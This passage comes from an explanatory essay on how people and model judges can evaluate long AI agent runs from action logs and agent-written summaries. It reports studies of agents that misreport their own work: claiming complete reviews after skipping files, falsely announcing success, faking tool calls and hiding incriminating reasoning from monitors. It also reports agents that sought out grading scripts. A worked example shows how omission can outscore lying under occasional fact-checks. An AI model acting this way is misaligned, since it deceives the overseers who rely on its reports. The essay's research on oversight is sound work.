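The trend was clear on short programming problems and on the broken-promise task, but weaker and sometimes absent on two other sets of tasks that the researchers examined closely. They also tested their method on models they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the leadership. It usually identified whom each model had been trained to please, but in three of four tests the model trained to please users appeared to favour the grader slightly.

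The graders in this study were automatic and the tasks were mostly code, so the percentages don't transfer to a retailer reading a business plan. An outsider with different tastes won't reward a model that has only learned to please one particular participant. But the study does suggest that a change of judge may not disrupt a model for long if it has learned to find out what its judge wants, because it can do the same with the next judge. In some tests, the o3 versions searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of attempts.

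Højmark and colleagues varied the grader's stated preferences without varying what it was said to see. What the judge sees matters at least as much for outside judging, because a model that tracked it could behave well where the record covers its actions and cut corners everywhere else. The same method could test for this by using one set of documents in which the judge reads the full action log and another in which he reads only the finished plan.

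## Checking long agent work from its record

An agent that behaves well only where its judge can see has less room to cut corners if the judge has the full action log. Over the six weeks, the shop owner's agent ran searches, opened files and rewrote forecasts, mostly unwatched. The log lets the retired retailer look at any of these steps, but he still needs the time to read it and the ability to recognise what went wrong.

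### What a log contains and how it grows

A log lists an agent's actions in order, usually with the result of each: a search and its hits, a command and its output, a click and the screen that followed. *Annotrace* (2026), which presents a tool for annotating logs, points out that entries can be nested. When one agent delegates part of a job to another, a single step may contain all of the second agent's decisions, tool calls and replies.

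Longer tasks produce longer logs, but entries vary a lot in size. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) examines failed office tasks that average 66 steps and about 14,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), failed runs by search agents average 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, which is roughly 50,000 words, or more than three hours of reading at an ordinary pace.

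The work of checking can grow faster than the log, because many errors show up only when a reader compares two distant steps. A log of 66 steps contains 2,145 pairs of steps, and one of 156 steps contains 12,090. Nobody compares every pair, but a reader who doesn't know which figures matter has many more places to look in the longer log.

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects failed agent runs that average 156 steps. In one, an agent planning a trip recorded nightly hotel prices as the price of a two-night stay. Later checks corrected a different arithmetic mistake in the budget but did not correct the hotel total. Someone who read only those checks would think the agent had budgeted carefully.

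### What reviewing costs and how often experts err

Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) spent 8 to 12 minutes on each run of an industrial workflow. In *Counsel* (2026), annotators took about 20 minutes for a customer-service run and 30 for a data-science coding run, even though a model had already marked possible errors. Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) report in *AgentHorizon* that an annotation company spent 212.5 working hours checking 850 recordings of computer work against instructions, or 15 minutes each. Nobody can read a 50,000-word log in that time, so reviewers of logs that long must skim or rely on a guide to the important parts.

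That guide is often a model. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 coding runs with more than 63,000 steps. Annotating them entirely by hand would have cost too much, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the annotations and two people checked them against the full log of each run. The search-agent project used a similar method.

In *Agent-as-a-Judge*, Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024) measured how often experts get such reviews wrong. Three experts checked 165 small software projects built by AI agents against lists of requirements. The first pass took 58 hours in total, or about seven minutes per project for each expert. Each pair of experts disagreed on roughly 10 to 30% of the verdicts. The three then spent another 28.5 hours debating until they agreed on every requirement.

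An expert's first verdicts disagreed with that consensus between 7% and 24% of the time, depending on the expert and the agent. A majority vote of the three experts disagreed with it only 5 to 6% of the time. Because the same three people produced the consensus, these figures leave out any mistake that all of them shared.

People agree more readily on whether a run failed than on where it went wrong. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), graduate students using a checklist agreed 89 to 99% of the time on whether the agent had completed the task. Agreement on which steps were errors was only moderate in *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), with a chance-corrected score of 0.54. Zhang and colleagues asked annotators, who knew each run had failed, to find the earliest decisive error the agent never repaired. Two annotators chose the same step 40% of the time, and in 38% of comparisons their choices were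 more than 20 steps apart. In the final labels, half of these errors came at least 48 steps before the end of the run.

The retailer can give the plan a low grade without knowing where it went wrong. But he has to find the error to tell whether the agent introduced a bad figure or copied it from the shop owner's spreadsheet.

### Three studies of people checking an agent

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three Microsoft Research studies of how well people catch an agent's errors. The agent, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser and displays its plan, every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Twelve employees of a large technology company took part in each study.

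In the first study, people gave the agent three tasks at once and could watch, interrupt or correct it, so they were participants rather than outside judges. One task was to work out how much a family would save on four visits to an aquarium by buying annual passes. The person and the agent together got this wrong in ten of twelve attempts. In six of these attempts, the agent estimated a child's price that it could not find. Three of the six people noticed, but none of them got the right answer.

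Results on the other tasks were better. Five of ten attempts to collect all the tuna appetisers from a recipe site were wrong, as was one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online basket. In that pizza attempt, the log recorded that the agent had added three items, and the person believed it, but the basket held only two. Reading the log more carefully would not have revealed the error, because the log was wrong.

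The second study came closer to outside judging. People saw finished runs they had not started and decided whether the agent's answer was correct. The researchers condensed each run by hand into one of three displays, and the full log remained available.

| Display | Wrong answers caught | Right answers accepted | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart of the agent's main steps | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 | 391 seconds |
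| Short text with links to screenshots | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 | 390 seconds |
| Checklist of requirements, with the agent's assumptions | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 | 525 seconds |

Each display came with its own three tasks, so the checklist may have done best partly because the errors in its tasks were easier to spot. It also took the longest to use, and the extra time may itself have helped.

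People who accepted wrong answers most often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But a sensible plan is weak evidence that the answer is right, because an agent can visit the right website, open the right page and then misread one number. The flowchart displayed the plan most prominently and hid such slips, which may be why people missed the most errors with it. Other people trusted a wrong answer because the display included evidence for it, without checking that the evidence was sufficient.

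The checklist, which left out the process, did not solve the problem either. Some people found it confusing because they could not tell how its items fitted into the run, and they went back to the full log more often than with the other displays.

### A faster interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, the researchers built the checklist into the full log. Each requirement had a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new people each judged eight finished runs, half with this interface and half with the old one. Half of the agent's answers were wrong. People had about five minutes per run and could use the web.

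The researchers report the results as Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual results spread, with a slight correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For example, when people correctly spotted a wrong answer, they took 271 seconds on average with the old interface and 230 with the new one. The standard deviation was about 62 seconds, so the 41-second difference is 0.67 standard deviations, or 0.65 after the correction. The minus sign in the table means the new interface was faster.

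| Measure | Old interface | New interface | Hedges' g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per verdict | 233 seconds | 221 seconds | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when the person caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence when the person missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |

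The published averages also imply that people caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface. The two additional correct verdicts with the new interface came from fewer rejections of right answers. So the new interface helped people find errors faster but did not help them find more, and those who missed an error were more confident that there was none.

The green ticks may explain some of that confidence. The researchers filled in the checklist from the agent's own account of its work, so if the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a tick. An agent that writes the whole summary would have even more control over what the reviewer believes.

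With 12 people, all of these results are uncertain. The interval for accuracy runs from a medium-sized loss to a large gain, so the study doesn't rule out an effect of the interface. By a standard calculation, a study would need about 1,700 verdicts per interface to have a good chance of detecting a true rise from 73% to 77%, and this one had 48. The interval for the speed-up includes zero. The interval for confidence barely excludes zero, and confidence was one of several comparisons, any of which could have produced a striking result by chance.

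The finding about confidence still deserves attention because the explanations in the second study support it. A log records what an agent did, but people also wanted to know what it had failed to do. One person trusted the agent to have searched thoroughly but said, "I can't really check that."

### Model judges and work that looks finished

Models also have trouble judging work that looks competent. Lù and colleagues had people record pairs of long computer tasks whose instructions differed in one important detail. They then swapped the instructions within each pair, which gave them recordings of someone doing the wrong task well. In one 115-step recording, the swapped instruction asks for a logo with a triangle, but the person draws a pentagon, then colours and exports it properly. When the researchers withheld the instructions from the model Qwen 3.6 27B, it called 98.9% of the recordings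 successful, whether or not they matched the instruction.

With the instructions, the best judge was GPT-5.5, which could search the recording with tools. On the harder tasks, it accepted 72% of the correct recordings and rejected 90% of the wrong ones, an average of 81%, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges were worst at identifying harmful side effects, such as a message posted to a channel for all staff. The only failures in the recordings are near misses made by people, so the scores may not carry over to agents that crash, loop or gradually lose track of the goal.

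### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

Even experts disagree about where a run went wrong, so a judge's agreement with their labels is a doubtful measure of whether it understood the failure. Canale and Soulis test diagnoses by acting on them. In their simulated online shop, agents handle refunds, recalls and stock corrections. The researchers collected 62 runs in which an agent failed reliably. They give the judge the full log, tell it that the run failed, and ask it to pick one step and propose one replacement action.

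They then restore the shop to its exact state before that step, carry out the replacement and let the same agent continue, five times. An agent may succeed on a second try without any help, so they also replay its original action at the same step five times as a placebo. The judge's score is the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with the placebo, in percentage points. In one run, several judges proposed a different email at step 43. The agent then succeeded five times out of five, against one in five with the placebo, for a score of 80. Another judge changed the refund at step 42. The agent then never succeeded, against three times in five with the placebo, for a score of −60.

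Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, with an average of 51 points, and the weakest model averaged 32. None of the differences between models was statistically reliable after correction for the number of comparisons, and five of the runs were not repaired by any model. An advantage of the measure is that it accepts any diagnosis that leads to a successful repair. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40, a judge can make it either read the policy or correct the payment. But a successful repair does not necessarily show where the failure began.

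Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs live. Before each irreversible action, such as a refund, the supervisor saw the run so far and could replace one action in the whole run. It did not know whether the run would fail, and 25 runs heading for success were mixed in. Four models did both jobs on the same 62 failures:

| Model | Diagnosis afterwards | Live oversight | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
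| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45.2 | 30.6 | −14.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.1 | 32.9 | −4.2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.1 | 45.5 | −1.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 32.3 | 35.5 | +3.2 |

Only the drop for GPT-6.1 Sol is statistically reliable. The model detected failing runs well, stepping in on all 62 of them and on only 3 of the 25 successful runs. But it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, and the agent could still make the same mistake afterwards. When the model diagnosed a failure after the run, it could place the correction where the mistake was. A model that explains failures well may be a poor choice for preventing them, though each of the other three models scored similarly on both tasks.

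These results come from one simulation with exact rules for success, and one agent produced 41 of the 62 failures. Nobody can return the real shop owner to week three the way a developer can restore a simulated shop to any step.

### Changing the evidence behind an answer

A judge reading a log may also want to know whether the agent's conclusion followed from what it found. Zhang and Li (2026) tested this in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* with 18 multiple-choice biology questions, each with a dataset that settles the answer. They ran AI agents on four versions of each dataset: the original, a copy with harmless changes, a copy with the key evidence removed, and a copy with the evidence reversed to support a different option.

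The agents built on Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the original data and 83% with no data. When the evidence was reversed, only 61% of their runs followed it. One agent noticed that the gene it needed was missing from the data and chose that gene anyway as "the only option left".

Two model judges then scored the runs. They received the question, the original answer key and a condensed log, but were not told about the edits. The condensed log kept the first 1,200 characters of each message, tool call and output. If the log was still longer than 40,000 characters, it kept only the first and last 20,000. The table shows how far scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, moved when the data changed. The last row gives the chance that a run following the reversed evidence scored higher than one that did not, where 0.5 means either was equally likely to score higher.

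| | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.6-Sol | Opus, new instruction | GPT, new instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless changes | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Evidence removed | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Evidence reversed | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Followed reversed evidence and scored higher | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.73 |

Both judges changed their scores a good deal when the evidence was reversed, but mostly in the wrong direction. They marked down the agents that followed the data because their answers no longer matched the answer key. A new instruction told the judges that matching the key was not enough and that an answer had to rest on the agent's own analysis. With this instruction and the same condensed logs, they usually preferred the agents that had followed the evidence. So the condensed logs still held much of what the judges needed, and the main problem was the standard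 they had first applied.

Giving a judge an outdated answer key is artificial, but a strong expectation could have the same effect. If the retailer is sure that shops in retail parks fail, he may approve any plan for a small unit without checking whether the forecasts support it.

Zhang and Li also prove that no judge can tell from a single run whether an agent's answer depended on the evidence. Two agents could leave identical logs on the original data, even if only one of them would change its answer when the evidence changed. The retailer can see in the log that the agent looked up the rent before it recommended the small unit. To find out whether the rent affected the recommendation, someone would have to run the agent again with a much lower rent for the retail park.

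### How much stronger models help

More capable models do better at some of this work. Zhang and colleagues gave five models the same 200 failed runs and asked them to find the step where each went wrong. When the models read the whole log at once, they found the exact step in 3.5% to 17% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did best. A method that first retrieves suspicious passages and then checks whether the error came from an earlier instruction raised the range to 13.5% to 31.5%. For four of the five models, switching to this method improved accuracy more than switching to the strongest model would have. Human annotators often disagree about the exact step, so no judge is likely to score close to 100%.

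Elsewhere the advantage of stronger models is less clear. In the replay tests, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, the flagship models of OpenAI and Anthropic, came 8th and 12th of 13. Fable's rank may understate its ability, because the Claude models ran below their highest reasoning setting, and using that setting raised the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5's score by 15 points. A small open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, did about as well as the best live supervisor.

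Models save a lot of time. In 2024, the judge built by Zhuge and colleagues checked the 165 software projects in about two hours for $31, while the three experts needed 86.5 hours. It matched their consensus on 84 to 92% of requirements, about as often as a single expert did. A developer can therefore have a model read every log, whereas people could read only a sample. But if the model often accepts work that looks competent but doesn't follow the instruction, training on its judgments will reward that work each time.

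## When an AI writes the summary the judge reads

At 250 words a minute, the retired retailer would read only 7.5% of a 50,000-word log in 15 minutes, so he could easily miss the one step that spoiled the plan. A one-page account of what happened would help, and an AI can write one in seconds. Such an account is a summary channel, which the judge reads instead of the record or alongside it.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes developers who give an agent a job without watching each step. The agent's report is then their main source on what it did, and later agents that continue the job rely on it too.

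The retailer had an advantage as a judge because the agent had no chance to influence him. He loses that advantage if the agent writes the summary he reads, because the agent then controls most of what he learns about the project, even if it knows nothing about his tastes.

### Adding a message to the model

In Lang and colleagues' model of partial observation, the judge's record depends only on what happened. They mention an AI that manages someone's assets and tells the owner they are growing when they are not, but they leave such cases out of their analysis. To include them, we can add a step after the run in which the agent, which knows at least part of what happened, sends the judge a message m. The judge scores m the same way as the record, by the expected value of the runs that could have produced it: Σ B(s′ | m) · G(s′). The same run can now lead to different messages, and training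 makes the high-scoring ones more likely, along with the actions that came before them.

An agent that writes the summary can wait until it knows how the work turned out and then choose the description that scores best. Without the summary, an agent trying to get a clean record would have to arrange it during the work. Changing a sentence also takes almost no effort, so it may be much easier than doing the work properly.

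In the supplier example, the agent had to check that a supplier would deliver at the price in the forecast. A successful check was worth 6, a disclosed failure 0 and a hidden failure −4. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure whenever the summary doesn't mention the check. After a failed check, the agent could write any of these:

| Message | Score | True? |
|---|---|---|
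| The supplier never confirmed the price | 0 | Yes |
| The forecast uses the price on the supplier's website | 5 | Yes |
| The supplier confirmed the price | 6, if the judge believes it | No |

Lying earns only one point more than omission, and someone may catch the lie. If a caught lie scores its true value of −4, and the chance of being caught is p, lying earns 6 − 10p on average. Omission does better once p is above 10%. Training with occasional fact-checks could produce an agent that hides every failure without ever writing a false sentence.

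The judge could treat silence about a check as a bad sign. An agent whose check had succeeded would mention it, so if agents never lie and the judge knows to look for the check, silence means it failed. He would then score silence at −4, and the agent would do better to disclose the failure. This works for a single check, but a one-page summary of six weeks has to leave out most of what happened.

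Suppose a typical plan depends on 40 such checks, of which 24 succeed and 16 fail, and the summary has room for ten. The agent always names ten successes. The judge knows this and the usual failure rate. Of the 30 checks the summary leaves out, 16 (53%) failed, so he scores each at about 0.67. The whole project gets 10 × 6 + 30 × 0.67 = 80 points, which is its true value.

The judge's scores discourage honesty even though he has made no mistake. If the agent reports one failure instead of one success, the true value rises by 4, because the client can now call that supplier. But if the judge scores the unmentioned checks as before, the score falls by 6.

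An agent that always named ten failures would do better with a judge who knew it did this. Only 6 of the 30 unmentioned checks would have failed, so he would score each of those 30 at 4 and the project at 120, again its true value. But as with the single check, training rewards one run at a time, and in any run the agent could gain 6 points by naming a success instead of a failure.

### What agents report about their own work

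Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each agent had to read a set of files and report how it had done the review. The files together were short enough for the models to take in at once, so the agents could have read them all. The researchers counted a file as opened if the agent saw even one line found only in that file.

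In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The table shows what the agent told the reader in its reports on those incomplete reviews, for all the models combined and for three of them separately.

| Model | Claimed a complete review | Did not mention the gap | Admitted the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 52.8% | 27.5% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.0% | 0.0% | 41.0% |
| Grok-4.6 | 9.8% | 65.9% | 24.4% |
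| GPT-5.6-luna | 56.4% | 39.7% | 3.8% |

Grok-4.6 seldom made a false claim, but it usually didn't mention the gap, so its readers were hardly better informed. A test for false statements alone would have rated it by far the most honest of the three.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap in their review missed even more, 77%, but their readers knew the review was incomplete.

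These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues built large, scattered sets of files because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. Yang and colleagues instead sampled 435 reports from real coding sessions and found at least one unfaithful claim in 37% of them. They counted claims that went beyond the evidence as well as claims that contradicted it, so some of the unfaithful claims may have been true.

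Users notice the problem too. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of what goes wrong when people delegate work to agents, counts 679 reports of an agent misstating what it had done, 10.3% of the total.

Selective reporting of correct numbers can mislead as much as reporting false ones. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) describes a test in which research agents trained many nearly identical models, submitted the best result for each dataset and mentioned this only in passing or not at all. The agents' transcripts show that they were aware of the practice. Once the tester removed the selection that broke the rules, little of the claimed improvement was left.

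### Honest mistakes and rewarded distortion

An agent can misreport its work without any incentive to do so. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, a user's database lacked some tables. The agent added code to create them and, apparently not realising that the code didn't work, reported that the tables would now exist. Only after the user got the same errors did the agent find that its code discarded every instruction it was supposed to carry out.

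Other misreports are harder to explain by ignorance. Smyth and colleagues found that agents that had read less than a tenth of the material falsely claimed a complete review about as often as agents that had read nearly all of it. If agents had simply lost track of a file or two, most of these claims should have come from those that had read nearly everything. More capable models from the same company should be better at keeping track, but they were no more likely to disclose a gap.

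Anthropic reports a related test in its June 2026 system card, a safety document for its models Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Models worked on problems whose answers could leak to them through the company's internal systems. Even when told to report any leak, Mythos 5 failed to do so in about 25% of the episodes in which it had seen one. Calling the use of leaked answers "cheating" made every Claude model tested less likely to mention it in the final explanation. But the models nearly always admitted it when asked directly afterwards, so they had noticed it.

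None of this proves that training caused the misreporting. A model might omit an embarrassing fact because people often do so in the text it learned from. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the training tasks may also have been too easy. If models always did the work they reported, they would never have learned to distinguish finishing a job from saying they had finished it. The difference would appear only later, on longer and more tedious jobs.

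A few cases offer more direct evidence. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI's model o3 made false claims about its own actions, and OpenAI attributed them to graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. The company then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in the file test were still misleading. Admitting that a task is impossible may be a different skill from admitting to skipping part of a possible one. In another case, which Yang and colleagues cite, developers trained a model to imitate the output of software tools. The model learned to add assurances of success, which raised the judge's scores without making the imitation more accurate.

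Training can also turn honest mistakes into a bias toward overstatement. Suppose an agent sometimes overstates its work and sometimes understates it by accident. A judge who relies on the agent's reports will score the overstated work higher, so training will make overstatement more common.

### Judges who believe the account

Training rewards a false report only when the judge believes it. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) had a model judge read an agent's actions, the results and the final answer. The judge passed 9 of 52 failed runs in a customer-service test and 23 of 47 in an online-shopping test. In one failed run, the booking tool returned an error because the payment did not add up. The agent still told the customer it had booked the flight, and the judge gave the agent a high score.

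The customer-service figure is weak evidence that confident accounts in particular mislead judges. The same judge passed 17% of the failed runs and only 2 of the 10 successful ones (20%), so it did hardly better than it would have by ignoring the runs. It was also a small model, with 7 billion parameters.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, tested larger judges. The material included 1,730 failed runs from a customer-service simulation, in which agents from eight model families handled flights, shop orders and phone problems. In 616 of these runs, the agent falsely claimed success in its last message. This happened in nearly half of the failures with flights and orders but only 3% of those with phones, where the simulated customer could check the result. The phone tasks also differed in other ways, so the checking may not explain the whole difference.

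Advani then asked five models to judge a sample of runs. The table shows the chance that a judge rated a falsely reported success as more likely to have failed than a real one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Judge | Whole run | Without the last message | Without any of the agent's prose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
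| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| o3-mini | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Advani concludes that the judges relied on confident closing language, but removing it raised their average only from 0.53 to 0.56, which suggests it was not the main problem. The judges seem to have been bad at working out from the tool results whether the task had succeeded, with or without the agent's account. The necessary information was available, since a simple classifier based on word frequencies reached about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so current models may do better.

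Wording still affected the scores when both runs had failed. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the judges rated failed runs with a confident ending 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completeness than those in which the agent admitted defeat. An agent trained on those scores would learn to claim success whenever it failed. When Advani had honest admissions rewritten in a confident style, the verdict changed in roughly 20 to 25% of cases.

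### Who writes the summary

A developer could assign the summary to another copy of the same model, or to a separate model that reads the log, rather than to the agent. Either change reduces the agent's influence, but the agent still produced the log.

| Writer | What the agent can still shape | What the change of writer removes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The log and every word of the summary | Nothing |
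| Another copy of the same model | The log, including its own commentary, the order of the work and what it records at all | The agent's choice of what to mention and how to word it |
| A separate model | The same log | The agent's choice of content and wording, and the habits that copies of one model share |

How the developer trains the model that writes the summaries matters as much as which model it is. A copy of the agent shares whatever the agent learned in training. If the grade for the work is also used to train that copy, it has the same incentive as the agent to make the work look good. A separate model doesn't have this incentive if it is rewarded for accuracy instead of the grade.

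A test in Anthropic's June 2026 system card gives some idea of how well a copy might do. The testers gave models transcripts of coding jobs with clear failures and asked them to summarize the work as though they had done it themselves. Earlier Claude models left out the failures more than half the time. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better, and Mythos 5 did only slightly worse than that. The testers had deliberately picked transcripts in which the original model had misled the user, so models probably leave out failures less often when summarizing ordinary jobs. A copy that knew it was reporting on someone else's work might also be more candid.

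Agents that delegate work already summarize other agents' reports. When Smyth and colleagues required agents to use helpers, the agents opened more files, but depending on the model, they did not disclose the gap in 83 to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete. Anthropic has acknowledged that Claude Opus 5 can pass on its helpers' claims without checking them. A summary that has passed through several agents may therefore be no more accurate than the first report.

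The log can mislead a separate model. Suppose the shop owner's agent wrote "compared rents across the retail park" in its notes and then put a guess into the forecast. A summariser that trusts the notes will repeat the claim, and the owner will think it has been independently confirmed. A summariser that checks the notes against the searches will find that the agent never looked up a rent. Giving each part of the work space in proportion to the time spent on it can also mislead. If the agent spent three days on careful work and its last hour on the guess, such a summary would barely mention the guess.

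The summariser can't report anything the agent kept out of the log. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that this model can control its written reasoning better than its predecessor and is less likely to put incriminating information there. The most worrying results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade its monitors, and the company found Astra better behaved overall. Even so, a summary based on that reasoning would contain less of the incriminating information that a judge most needs.

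Some agents have even falsified the log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by the evaluator METR of the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls, and the agents expected a scorer to inspect their work. A separate summariser can't protect against this unless it can compare the log with records that the agent could not change.

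A drawback of using a separate summariser is that it can't report doubts the agent didn't write down. If the agent was unsure of a figure, it could honestly tell the judge so, but a separate summariser will present the figure with the same confidence as all the others.

### Selection and wording

A summariser with no stake in the grade still has to choose what to include and how to word it. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) notes that models alter, omit or add information when they summarise, and says the resulting changes of emphasis may bias readers. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared news summaries by 27 models with human-written ones. The models' summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis or omission that affects how readers interpret events. The rate varied a lot by topic and was higher for science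 and public health.

Wording can change decisions even when the facts are the same. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026), students chose between a safe option and a gamble, with outcomes described as either lives saved or lives lost. They could first open cards with more information. The share of decisions favoring the gamble differed by 19 percentage points between the two wordings when students had opened at most one card, but showed no clear difference when they had opened more.

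That is only weak evidence that the retailer could protect himself by reading part of the log as well as the summary, because the students chose how many cards to open, and those who opened more may have been harder to sway anyway. Each topic also appeared with only one wording, so differences between topics could have produced some of the gap. Letting models open cards did not reliably fix the problem. The difference between the wordings was within 10 points in only 6 of 18 comparisons, and two models still had gaps of 28 to 66 points.

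The retailer may not notice that an AI has shaped the account. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers could not reliably tell whether a person or a model had written a research abstract, or whether a model had edited it. Readers who knew the authorship most often preferred abstracts written by a person and edited by a model. Neither experiment asked people to grade an agent's work, so we still don't know how much a slanted summary would change the grade.

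### When leaving things out helps

An AI may leave information out for reasons other than hiding it. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) examines whether an assistant with exactly the same reward as the user would ever do best by limiting what the user sees.

They say an action interferes with observations if another action would have had the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward but given the human a more informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state of the world, but could not produce the first from the second. A full list of hotels is more informative than the same list with three names crossed out at random, because someone with only the shortened list can't reliably recover the missing names.

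In one of their examples, a user wants to install the software toolkit CUDA and asks an assistant for a list of the available versions. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software, but she does not, and it can tell her only through the list. Its best move is to remove the incompatible versions. Considered alone, this action is interference. But if she knows that the assistant always removes incompatible versions, she can learn from the shorter list which versions work, and she could not have learned this from the full list.

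Emmons and colleagues therefore also define interference for a whole policy, which takes into account what the human can infer from knowing the assistant's habits. They prove that the assistant and the human always have a best pair of strategies with no interference in this second sense. They also prove that an assistant that can send messages without penalty or limit never needs to hide anything to get the best result. It could show the full list and mark the versions that work. In practice, messages take time to read and people misunderstand them, so the researchers expect interference to remain useful.

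Their second example is closer to a summary. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The worse one is worth 0, and the better one is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A long manual tells her which setting is better and by how much, while a short note tells her only which is better. The researchers' model of human error assumes she is more likely to choose correctly when the difference seems large. With the note, she expects the better setting to be worth 4, the average of 1 and 7, and picks it 98% of the time. With the manual, she picks it 99.9% of the time when it is worth 7 but only 73% of the time when it is worth 1. On average she gets 3.93 with the note and 3.86 with the manual.

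The note does better only because this model assumes people are careless about small differences. The model leaves out the effort of reading a long manual, which is the more obvious reason to prefer a note and would increase its advantage.

The third reason to interfere is to find out what the user wants. An assistant might misdescribe a choice to see which option she picks, then use what it learns in later decisions. It no longer has this reason if she can tell it her preferences.

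Emmons and colleagues also simulated a user choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide products from her. Only the user could see one half of what mattered about each product, and the assistant could see the other half for some products. When the assistant had no information of its own, every product it hid made the result worse. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding poor products, up to the point where it hid too much that she could have judged herself. When she chose almost at random, the assistant did best by choosing for her, hiding all but one product.

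All these results assume that the assistant and the human share a reward, but an agent trained on a judge's score does not share the human's reward. In another CUDA example, the installation works half the time, and the user can then run an experiment that gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it did not. Without a log, running the experiment would lose her half a point on average, so she does nothing and gets 0. With a log, she runs it only after a successful installation and gets 0.5 on average. An assistant that shares her reward will therefore turn the log on and reveal its failures, whereas the agents that Lang and colleagues trained on a judge's score learned to hide theirs.

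The same omission can also suit one reader and mislead another. The shop owner may be glad if the agent leaves out the eleven units that were too expensive, because she only has to choose among the rest. The retailer needs to know about those eleven because he wants to check whether the agent searched properly. A summary written to help her decide can be a poor basis for grading the agent, even if its writer was honest.

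Doing without summaries would not solve the problem, because the retailer would then rely on whatever part of the log he happened to read. If one crucial failure occupies a single step and he reads 7.5% of the steps at random, he has a 7.5% chance of finding it. The agents in the file test admitted to an incomplete review about 20% of the time. The two figures describe different tasks, but they suggest that he could still learn more from a fairly unreliable summary than from 15 minutes with the log. However, a misleading summary also gives him a reason to stop looking. He could use the summary to decide which parts of the log to read, but if the agent wrote it, he is least likely to open the steps the agent left out.

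## Ways to give the judge context the agent does not choose

The retailer needs to find the steps worth reading without relying on the agent's account of its own work. He can use software that arranges the log so that each claim sits next to its evidence, or he can read excerpts picked at random. He won't learn about the shop owner's daughter either way, so he has to get some of the missing context by asking the shop owner or waiting until the shop has opened. Most of these methods still let the agent influence his judgment somewhat, though usually less than a summary written by the agent would.

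### Putting each claim next to its evidence

In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) turn an agent's log into an "Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph". A program first cuts the log into pieces of evidence, each of which is either a paragraph the agent wrote or a tool call with its result. Every piece keeps its original wording and position in the log.

The program then groups the pieces into behaviours, each made up of a user request, what the agent did about it and what the agent reported back. It groups behaviours by task and links tasks when one refers to or follows another. It does all this with fixed rules rather than a language model, so no AI decides which steps look important.

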